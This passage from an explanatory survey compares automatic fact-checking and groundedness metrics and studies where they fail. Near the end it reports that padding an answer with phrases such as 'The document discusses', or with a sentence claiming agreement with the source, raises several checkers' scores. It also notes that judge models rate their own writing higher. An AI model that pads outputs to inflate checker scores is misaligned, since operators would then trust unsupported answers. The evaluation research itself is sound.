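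Both methods depend on how a model divides the text. In one example from the FActScore data, a single sentence credits Ylona Garcia with appearances in three TV programmes: *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. Wikipedia supports only the first. The splitting step turned the sentence into eight claims, which the annotators labelled as follows:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various TV shows | Supported |
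| She was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
| She was in *Wansapanataym Presents* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| She was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight claims are supported, so the sentence scores 0.50. Other ways to divide it are just as defensible. Counting one claim per programme gives 1/3, or 0.33. Treating the sentence as a single claim gives 0, because part of it is unsupported. Dropping the two irrelevant claims from the original eight gives 4/6, or 0.67. In every case, the sentence gives the reader the same one supported credit and two unsupported ones.

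Vague claims can lower the score further. "She was in *ASAP*" is clear when checked against only Garcia's page, but a web search for it may find nothing useful. If the claim were then counted as unsupported, the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.38. Unverifiable claims also lower the score. If the sentence had also called the programmes beloved, that would add a ninth claim with no possible support, and the score would be 0.44.

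Repetition gives some facts extra weight. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house is a Napoleonic museum, the first two claims are trivially true and raise the average even if the ranking is false.

Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. One answer in Song and colleagues' data included the claim that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search may confirm both the win and the reputation without showing that one led to the other. A checker that keeps the sentence whole is more likely to find no page that supports all of it.

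### VeriScore: extracting only what a search could settle

VeriScore, proposed by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim describes one event or state, with the details needed to identify it. The model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, plus the user's question if there is one, so it can replace pronouns with names during extraction. VeriScore therefore doesn't need SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a model judges the claim from the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results. The final score is F1@K, where K is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to that kind of question.

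Three raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, or 93%. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and because the team left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money.

Even with better claims, a search often can't settle whether they are true. When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues took 15 of the inconclusive claims and searched further, reading whole pages instead of excerpts. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and couldn't settle the other 11. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a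 claim it labels "unsupported" has rarely been shown to be false.

The length problem from F1@K also remains. On a set of questions that mostly need short answers, with K set to 4, GPT-4o had a larger share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%). It still got a lower VeriScore because it averaged only 3.4 claims per answer, compared with Haiku's 5.5.

Running VeriScore on 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, which few companies could afford for every reply. Song and colleagues therefore trained small open models to do both steps, but extraction still took about four hours for 400 answers on one graphics card. VeriScore is still used to evaluate models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims.

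### MedScore: advice that depends on a condition

Medical answers are harder to split than biographies because much of their content is advice, reassurance or conditional statements. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply saying that if certain tests are rare, the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore's prompt split this into separate claims that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon and that "they" may recommend a specialist. The first two claims state as fact what was only a condition in the reply, and the third omits that condition.

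MedScore uses a new splitting prompt with eight medical examples and instructions for avoiding such errors. The model also receives the surrounding text, so it can keep a condition attached to the advice. To test the prompt, Huang and colleagues took 300 doctors' replies from a Reddit forum and had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite them, explaining terms and adding sympathy without changing the recommendations. They split each rewritten answer with all three methods and checked the claims against GPT-4o's memory, the memory of the medical model OpenBioLLM, the doctor's original reply, and passages from medical literature. They removed Wikipedia from the literature collection because searches sometimes returned plots of medical TV shows and films.

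| Splitting method | Claims per answer | GPT-4o's memory | OpenBioLLM's memory | Doctor's reply | Medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

The same answers score from 32% to 95%. Some of this spread arises because the scores measure different things. Comparing an answer with the doctor's reply measures whether the reply supports the answer's claims. "I spoke with your doctor" passes that check if the reply contains it, but no medical textbook could support it. Huang and colleagues advise against relying on any single score.

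A high score is not evidence of good splitting either, because a method can score high by extracting only easy claims. In a more direct test, two annotators labeled the claims themselves. They judged 28 of MedScore's 39 claims valid (72%), compared with 14 of FActScore's 75 (19%) and 9 of VeriScore's 10 (90%). These claims came from only three answers, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

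VeriScore's weakness here is that it misses claims. It found none in 44 of the 300 answers, and its percentages in the table exclude those answers. On a second set of health answers, written by ordinary users on Yahoo, it found none in 54%. One of these suggested starvation or laxatives as a quick way to lose weight, while adding that this was not healthy. MedScore extracted three claims from it. When an answer has no extracted claims, the share of supported claims is 0/0, so an operator has to decide how to handle it. If the software treats it as a pass, dangerous advice can reach the user unchecked.

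### What an answer leaves out

An answer can also mislead even when every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but not how she got back into it and became queen. F1@K cannot detect this omission because any supported claim counts towards K, however trivial.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, published in October 2025, look for the particular facts that are missing. They start from a collection of texts that should contain everything important about the question, and compute

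comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

They tried three ways to find the two groups. The first splits the answer and the texts into claims, removes irrelevant ones and tests which claims entail which. An answer with 20 claims and texts with 60 would require 5,940 comparisons. The second writes questions about the material, answers them from the draft and from the texts, and compares the results. The third and simplest gives everything to a language model in one prompt and asks what the answer covers and what it misses.

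When people checked 50 samples, the simplest method, a single prompt, had produced fully correct lists in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the entailment method. However, it was less consistent across language models, and on long texts it sometimes failed to match facts that the answer had worded differently. It also gives higher scores than the question method, averaging 0.83 compared with 0.71 on the same answers from one model.

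All three methods treat the texts as correct. If a shop's outdated returns page is in the collection, an answer will lose points for correctly leaving out the old 30-day deadline.

Missing facts also differ in importance. A biography of Mary I that leaves out her reign has a worse gap than one that leaves out a minor title. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, published in April 2026, have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for how central it is to the topic (s). The weight of a fact is

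w = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

and the weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the facts. With α and β both set to 1, a fact rated 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 3 and 3 has a weight of 1, and one rated 2 and 2 has a weight of 0.5. An answer that covers only the first of these three facts has a plain recall of 0.33 but a weighted recall of 2/3.5, or 0.57.

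Jafari and colleagues found that the six models they tested covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full set. Making more claims did not always raise coverage by much. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact and reached a plain recall of 44.4% with a precision of 28.6%, while GPT-4o-mini made about five and reached 42.6% with a precision of 38.6%.

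The paper concludes that models are much better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact, recall was higher than precision for three of the six models. Some of the precision figures are also implausibly low. GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored 13.3%, whereas human annotators found 58.3% of the older ChatGPT's claims about the same 183 people supported. This is probably because FActScore searches for new passages for every claim, while this method retrieves one set of documents per question and judges all the claims against it. A true claim that those documents don't mention counts as unsupported, so an operator who cut every unsupported claim by this measure would delete about 87% of the claims in a typical GPT-4o-mini biography.

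## MiniCheck and FACTS Grounding: checking an answer against a document

FActScore and SAFE have to find evidence before judging a claim. Many products already have the evidence, because the software has fetched a page for the chatbot to answer from or the user has uploaded a report to summarise. The checker then only has to check whether this text supports the answer. This tests groundedness, so the shop's outdated 30-day deadline would still pass.

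In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a small model that checks each sentence of an answer against a document and costs very little to run. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a Google DeepMind benchmark, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had three large language models check the whole answer against the whole document.

### Matching sentences with sentences

The first attempts gave an entailment model the whole document and the whole summary at once. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), the model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. Entailment models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, so they do badly on long texts.

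SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. If Eᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence i supports answer sentence j, and the answer has N sentences, the score is

S = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

In the same example, the best matches for the three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. An operator would learn more from the 0.04 than from the average. A second version of SummaC has a small trained layer that uses all the scores for a sentence, not only the highest. It was about five percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on six sets of labelled summaries.

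AlignScore (2023) uses one model trained on data from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. It cuts the document into chunks of about 350 words, scores each answer sentence against every chunk, and averages each sentence's best score. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes this method.

### When support needs two sentences

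One of MiniCheck's training documents concerns the Tijuana Stadium, where more than 5,000 migrants had set up camp. Renovations had recently doubled the stadium's capacity, which was previously 1,500. Together, these two facts support the claim that it holds 3,000 people. Suppose a longer report gives them several paragraphs apart, and an entailment model produces these probabilities of support:

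| Sentence in the document | "The stadium holds 3,000" | "Over 5,000 people are staying there" |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 people have set up camp in the stadium. | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Renovations recently doubled its capacity. | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| It held 1,500 before the renovations. | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Best match | 0.08 | 0.97 |

SummaC would flag the claim about capacity, although the document supports it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a false claim that the stadium holds 4,000 would presumably score about as low.

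A checker that reads larger chunks can get this right, but only if both sentences fall in the same chunk. MiniCheck's chunks are about 500 words long, and it accepts a claim if any single chunk supports it. If the two facts were 2,000 words apart, no chunk would contain both. A large judge that reads the whole document would have both facts, but it would still have to connect them.

### Teaching a small model to combine sentences

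Tang, Laban and Durrett thought that older checkers failed on such claims because their training data rarely required combining sentences. People had labelled too few real errors to train on, so the team had GPT-4 write examples that did require it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a sentence from Wikipedia into facts. Here they are that over 5,000 people were staying at the stadium and that it holds 3,000.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as the old capacity and the doubling.
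3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words but doesn't draw the conclusions.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents that each leave out one sentence of a pair, so that one fact should lose its support.

The last step often failed. GPT-4 found that 53% of these documents still supported the claim, and the team discarded them.

The program then pairs each document with the full claim, single facts, and combinations of facts. A document that doesn't mention the renovations still supports the claim about 5,000 people but not the one about capacity. The same claim can be supported in one example and unsupported in another, so the model has to check each fact.

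Because GPT-4's documents may not resemble real ones, a second method starts from news articles. It cuts an article into three parts and has GPT-4 summarise each in one sentence. It then deletes sentences from a part one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also checks each summary against the other two parts.

Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset and used them all to train Flan-T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters. Three of the researchers labelled 80 examples by hand, settled their disagreements, and found that about a fifth of the automatic labels were wrong. Even so, leaving out the 14,000 examples lowered the model's score on the team's main test from 74.7% to 59.9%.

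### The comparison with GPT-4

That test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten existing datasets. Each of its roughly 13,000 test items has a document, a claim and a human label, and most of the claims come from language models. The share of unsupported claims runs from 10% in one dataset to 77% in another, so plain accuracy would reward a checker for always giving the commoner label. Tang, Laban and Durrett used balanced accuracy instead:

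balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged)

Guessing scores 50%. A checker that catches 80% of errors and passes 90% of good claims scores 85%, whatever the share of errors.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
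| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | $0.85 |

MiniCheck therefore came within a point of GPT-4 on average, at less than a 400th of the cost, but the gap varied with the kind of text. GPT-4 led by 80% to 72% on Wikipedia claims checked against the pages they cite, while MiniCheck led by 75% to 68% on answers from search engines. Both scored 59% on answers to experts' questions, not far above guessing.

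MiniCheck's lead over the older checkers depends partly on the threshold, which the table sets at the midpoint of each checker's scale. When the team used labelled examples to choose a threshold for each dataset, the trained version of SummaC rose to 71.3% and AlignScore to 72.2%, while MiniCheck's score barely changed, at 75.1%. An operator switching from AlignScore to MiniCheck would therefore gain only about three points with labelled data, but more without it, because MiniCheck works well at its default threshold.

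The team also tested splitting sentences into separate claims, as FActScore does. Splitting lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points and raised GPT-4's by 0.3. It also required two to four times as many checks. Splitting may still be worth doing when a sentence fails, because MiniCheck's score doesn't show which part of the sentence is wrong.

### LLM-AggreFact in 2026

The benchmark's maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the models it beat date from 2024. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is a successor to MiniCheck with about nine times as many parameters.

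Newer results come from papers about individual checkers. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (September 2026) gives a balanced accuracy of 78.6% for Jev. Jev is a decision model, which chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) presents a commercial checker as equal to the best published ones on this benchmark. Both authors are founders of the company that sells the checker.

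Jev's figure is only about four points above MiniCheck's from 2024, and the comparison is rough because the benchmark has more than doubled in size. Faulty labels may explain some of the slow progress. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found at least 9.1% of the fact-checking examples it examined ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. If LLM-AggreFact has similar problems, a one-point lead means little. The same study found Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B well behind OpenAI's o1 on two datasets that require complex reasoning, so a small checker is a riskier choice when it takes several steps of inference to tell whether a document supports a claim.

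### FACTS Grounding: three large judges

FACTS Grounding consists of 1,719 human-written requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The model under test must answer at length from the document alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every response on two questions.

The judges first check whether the response serves the request. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported by the document but useless. Without this step, a model could get a high score by writing vague answers. The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges reject it. These disqualifications lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%.

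Second, the judges check whether the document supports the response. A judge must fail the whole response if even one claim that needs support lacks it. A model's score is the percentage of its responses that pass, averaged over the three judges.

The benchmark averages the scores of three judges because judges favour their own writing. These three rated their own responses 3.23% higher, on average, than those of other models. Averaging cuts that advantage to about a third for a model that is also a judge. Google's models took the first three places. Without Google's judge, they would still hold the first two, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet would narrowly take third.

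The judges also differed in strictness. On the public half of the benchmark, Gemini passed 88% of Claude's responses before any disqualifications, while GPT-4o passed 73%.

### Testing the judges against people

To choose the judges' instructions, Jacovi and colleagues collected human labels for about 400 responses and tried seven prompts with each judge. They kept the prompt with the best macro-F1, which gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. These are the results for the chosen prompts, with counts calculated from the published rates:

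| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, of 62 | Grounded responses flagged, of 344 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 18 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 | 39 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 59 | 0.70 |

Even with its best prompt, Gemini missed more than half of the ungrounded responses. The choice of prompt made a large difference. With a prompt taken from another benchmark, GPT-4o caught only one of the 62 ungrounded responses. Its plain accuracy was still higher than with the chosen prompt (84% against 81%), because most of the responses were grounded and it passed nearly all of them. The prompt that worked best for Gemini and GPT-4o tells the judge to go through the response sentence by sentence and quote the passage that supports each one.

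Missed errors do limited harm in a ranking if they affect all models about equally. They matter more in a check before delivery, where each one lets a bad answer reach a user. An operator could flag a draft whenever any of the three judges rates it ungrounded. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, this would catch about 92% of ungrounded responses and flag 30% of grounded ones. In practice it would probably catch fewer ungrounded responses, because some errors are hard for every judge to detect.

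The judges were worse at deciding whether a response served the request. Their macro-F1 on that question was only 0.55 to 0.61.

### The later FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) added three benchmarks to FACTS Grounding, which test answers to questions about images, answers from memory and answers found by searching the web. It kept the grounding requests but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On a new set of 320 labelled responses, each new judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the old ones.

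These results are still modest. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 42 of the 252 grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly flagged 69. A program that passed every response would have agreed with the human labels more often than either judge, though it would have caught no errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on grounding at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. The judging panel no longer included an Anthropic model, which may have slightly lowered the scores of Anthropic's models, but the bias measured earlier is too small to explain this gap. Knowledge can also improve while grounding gets worse. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on grounding (69.0% against 74.2%).

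### Cost and delay on live traffic

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five decision models against GPT-6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, in October 2026. One of their tests used 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, of which 943 contained something that the supplied text contradicted or didn't support. Three judges were almost level in balanced accuracy:

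| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Cost per 1,000 answers | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 | 2.00 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 | 0.28 |

Suppose a product generates 1,000 answers and 50 are bad. Perplexity Decider would catch 34 of the bad answers and mistakenly flag about 30 good ones. GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 and mistakenly flag about 274. An operator that withholds every flagged answer would probably prefer Perplexity Decider, while one that sends flagged answers to a human reviewer might accept GPT-6 Sol if errors are serious enough.

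A judge that does well on one kind of error can do badly on another. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model that the study used as a decision model, was the best of the six at spotting invented facts without a document, but its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth was only 64%.

Liu and colleagues also tried combining judges. A majority vote of the three best decision models did worse on RAGTruth than the best one alone, since two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. They got better results by letting the strongest judge decide first and passing only its least confident cases to another. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about two points above GPT-6 Sol, at a few per cent of its cost. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same answers they used to measure accuracy, but a fairer procedure lowered the results by at most half a point.

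Such a cascade needs a first judge that reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor choice because, across all five kinds of error in the study, it stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its mistakes.

An operator that can't send its documents to another company needs a checker it can run itself. The $0.24 spent on MiniCheck bought about 18 minutes on one graphics card, which works out to roughly 12 checks a second. At that rate, checking an eight-sentence answer against one short page takes under a second. Checking every fact in a FActScore biography against five passages takes 130 to 205 checks, or 11 to 17 seconds. Some live systems avoid these repeated checks by labelling the answer's tokens in one pass.

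A small general model is another option, but it may be a poor judge. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing numbers of errors in correct answers and measured the correlation between the number of errors and each checker's score, where −1 is the best possible result. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reached −0.63 as a judge. An entailment model reached −0.82 after the larger Gemma 3 12B had split up the sentences for it.

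The full FACTS procedure is the hardest to run on live traffic. It takes six judge calls per answer, three for each of its two questions, and the three that check support must include the whole document. The calls can run in parallel to limit the delay, but the operator still pays for all six. Operators can afford this when testing a model before release or checking a sample of answers afterwards, but rarely for every reply.

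## Three tests of the metrics themselves

A benchmark average shows how often a checker is right, but not which answers it gets wrong or what affects its score. Three studies examined these questions directly by comparing several checkers on the same claims, editing summaries in ways that shouldn't matter, and making correct answers gradually worse.

### Similar averages, different verdicts

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-ran five checkers on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, whose labels measure groundedness. It split one dataset, RAGTruth, into its four parts, making 14 test sets. Two of the checkers were prompted OpenAI models, and three came from the MiniCheck family.

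The two best checkers had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. To see whether they flagged the same claims, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each checker flags 30 claims and 20 of them are the same, the overlap is 20/40, or 50%. The actual overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 test sets and below 65% on nine. It was lower on the sets where unsupported claims were rare, as they would be in most products. An operator that replaced one checker with the other could therefore withhold quite different answers.

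Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how strict a checker is. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both scored about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates were nearly the reverse. For each checker, these two rates differed by more than 20 points on half of the test sets.

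### Estimating how often a system errs

Operators also use checkers to estimate how often a model makes unsupported claims, for example when choosing between two models. On one set of interview summaries, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points, and one of the MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11.2. If the true share were 20%, their estimates would be about 8% and 31%. For whole summaries, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points, because a single wrong label can change the verdict.

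A standard correction uses the checker's known error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The checker in the opening example flagged 135 of 1,000 answers, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The formula gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true share. But if the operator had estimated the false-alarm rate at 12%, the result would be 0.022, less than half the true share.

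Godbole and Jia compared this formula with two ways of adjusting the threshold. They adjusted the threshold using labelled answers from one model, then estimated the error rates of five other models. The table shows how far off the estimates were on average, in percentage points.

| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Formula | Threshold that matches the known error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
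|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Choosing the threshold that reproduced the known error rate gave the best estimates on all four parts. Choosing the one with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four, presumably because a threshold can have high balanced accuracy despite many false alarms when errors are rare, and each false alarm inflates the estimate. A threshold that works well for stopping bad drafts may therefore give a poor estimate of how many there are.

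The checkers were somewhat safer for ranking models. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of model pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, but they erred only by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or by missing one. No checker significantly preferred one model when the labels showed that the other was significantly better.

### Copied wording and distant evidence

Suppose a returns page says, "The shop accepts returns within 30 days." The false claim "The shop accepts returns within 14 days" shares four of its six word pairs with the page, while the true claim "You have 30 days to send items back" shares one of its seven. A checker that relies on shared wording will tend to pass the false claim and flag the true one.

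Godbole and Jia found this pattern in all five checkers. When an unsupported claim shared many word pairs with the document, the checkers often missed it, catching only about half of such claims in summaries and long answers. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when their wording differed from the document's. Shared wording is still a useful clue, since copied sentences usually are supported. But an operator using such a checker will penalise models that explain a document in their own words.

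Checkers that read a document in chunks, as MiniCheck does, have a separate problem with claims whose support is spread across distant parts of it. Godbole and Jia tested this by giving Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can read the whole document, chunks of 500 tokens instead. They looked at claims whose matching words no longer fell within one chunk. On eight of 11 datasets, the checker changed its verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

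In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, their program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds w neighbouring sentences on each side. The checker scores the summary sentence against each snippet and keeps the highest score. The program then averages these highest scores over the summary. The table shows how the average score changed when w rose from 0 to 2. UniEval is a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary.

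| Checker | Stories | Judgments | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| AlignScore | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| UniEval | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.5, AlignScore would reject the average summary of a judgment when given single sentences, and pass the same summary when given each sentence with two neighbours on each side. Mujahid and colleagues treat the higher scores as an improvement, but they had no human labels to confirm this. Experts wrote the story summaries, though, so their average of 0.19 probably reflects support that the metric missed more than real errors.

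They also looked at general claims, such as a one-sentence plot summary, which resemble many sentences in the source. On stories and judgments, these claims scored lower than specific ones. That fits the idea that checkers do worse when the evidence is spread out, but without labels, the general claims may instead have been less accurate. On the papers, general claims scored higher, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

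### Hard cases and harmless edits

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) asked how much of a checker's success depends on surface clues. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels using only features such as shared word pairs, shared names and the length of the summary relative to the source. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong.

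All six checkers did best on the easy summaries and worst where surface clues failed. The two oldest, SummaC and the question-answering method QuestEval, dropped sharply. UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini (prompted for a score) held up better on cases of medium difficulty but still did poorly on the hard ones.

Some of this drop follows from how they chose the cases. In the hard cases, the usual surface clues are misleading, so any checker that uses them will do worse there, even if they help it overall. Human labelling mistakes are also likely to be among the hard cases. The result is good evidence that checkers use surface clues, but it doesn't show how often those clues would mislead them in a product.

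To test the scores more directly, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had minimally corrected. They also had a GPT-4 model paraphrase, simplify or reorder the summaries without changing the facts. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a harmless edit. GPT-4o-mini came closest. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after corrections, and some other checkers' scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections.

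Negation was a particular problem for MiniCheck and UniEval, which often gave a lower score when an edit replaced "mistakenly believed" with a phrase like "did not realize". Mujahid and colleagues found the same weakness in both metrics on long documents, and it was worst for MiniCheck on legal text. Otherwise, their edits barely changed MiniCheck's scores, but on stories and papers those scores were already so low that they could not fall much further.

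In another edit, the model added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary that contained an error. For most checkers, this raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. Averaging may be the cause. If one of two sentences is supported, the average is 0.50, and adding a copied sentence, which is also supported, raises it to 0.67 even though the error remains.

### Padding an answer

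The next test used padding that contains no facts at all. Ramprasad and Wallace searched high-scoring summaries for unusually common word pairs and found "the document" and "document discusses" among them. They then added the fragment "The document discusses" to other summaries. One padded answer reads:

> Water exhibits a phenomenon known as 'structural memory.' The document discusses.

MiniCheck gave the original sentence 0.005 and the padded version 0.49. Other checkers' scores changed in response to a sentence saying that the summary or claim agrees with the document. The table compares selected examples, each with a different original sentence. The fourth column is the average of the second and third.

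| Checker | Original | Padding alone | Average of the two | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the padded score equals the average. The unsupported sentence apparently kept its low score, and averaging hid it. An operator who acts on the lowest sentence score would still catch the sentence. Scores from AlignScore and SummaC rose more than averaging can explain, so using the lowest score may not be enough for them.

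These are extreme examples. Across all the summaries, padding raised these four checkers' scores by about 0.10 to 0.15. This was roughly as much as a factual correction raised them, and often more than the difference in scores between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed with padding.

This matters even if nobody is cheating. An ordinary draft might end by saying that the summary covers the document's main points, and that sentence could raise a bad draft's score above the threshold.

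GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. It sometimes relied on its own memory instead of the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia articles and altered versions that contradict them. If an altered article placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, for instance, a groundedness check should score "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" higher than "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". With altered articles, GPT-4o-mini scored the true but unsupported statement higher in 3.1% of cases. With the original articles, it scored the unsupported statement higher in only 0.2%.

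The judge still followed the source in the great majority of cases. But its failures arise when the document contradicts what it learned in training, as a company's documents may after a price or rule changes.

### Damaging correct answers step by step

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall as an answer gets worse. They ran the experiments in 2025 and published this version in September 2026. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a correct answer of a few sentences, and had a language model paraphrase the answer. A program then marked the factual details in the paraphrase, left out any that repeated words from the question, and divided most of the rest into four groups. A language model replaced one group at a time with plausible errors, producing four versions, each with more errors than the last.

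In one answer about American independence, the first step changes 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and the second changes the year to 1781. By the fourth step, Spain has replaced Britain as the colonies' former ruler.

The best method was factual correctness, a metric from RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for testing systems that answer from documents. It splits both the answer and a correct reference answer into claims, then checks each list against the other:

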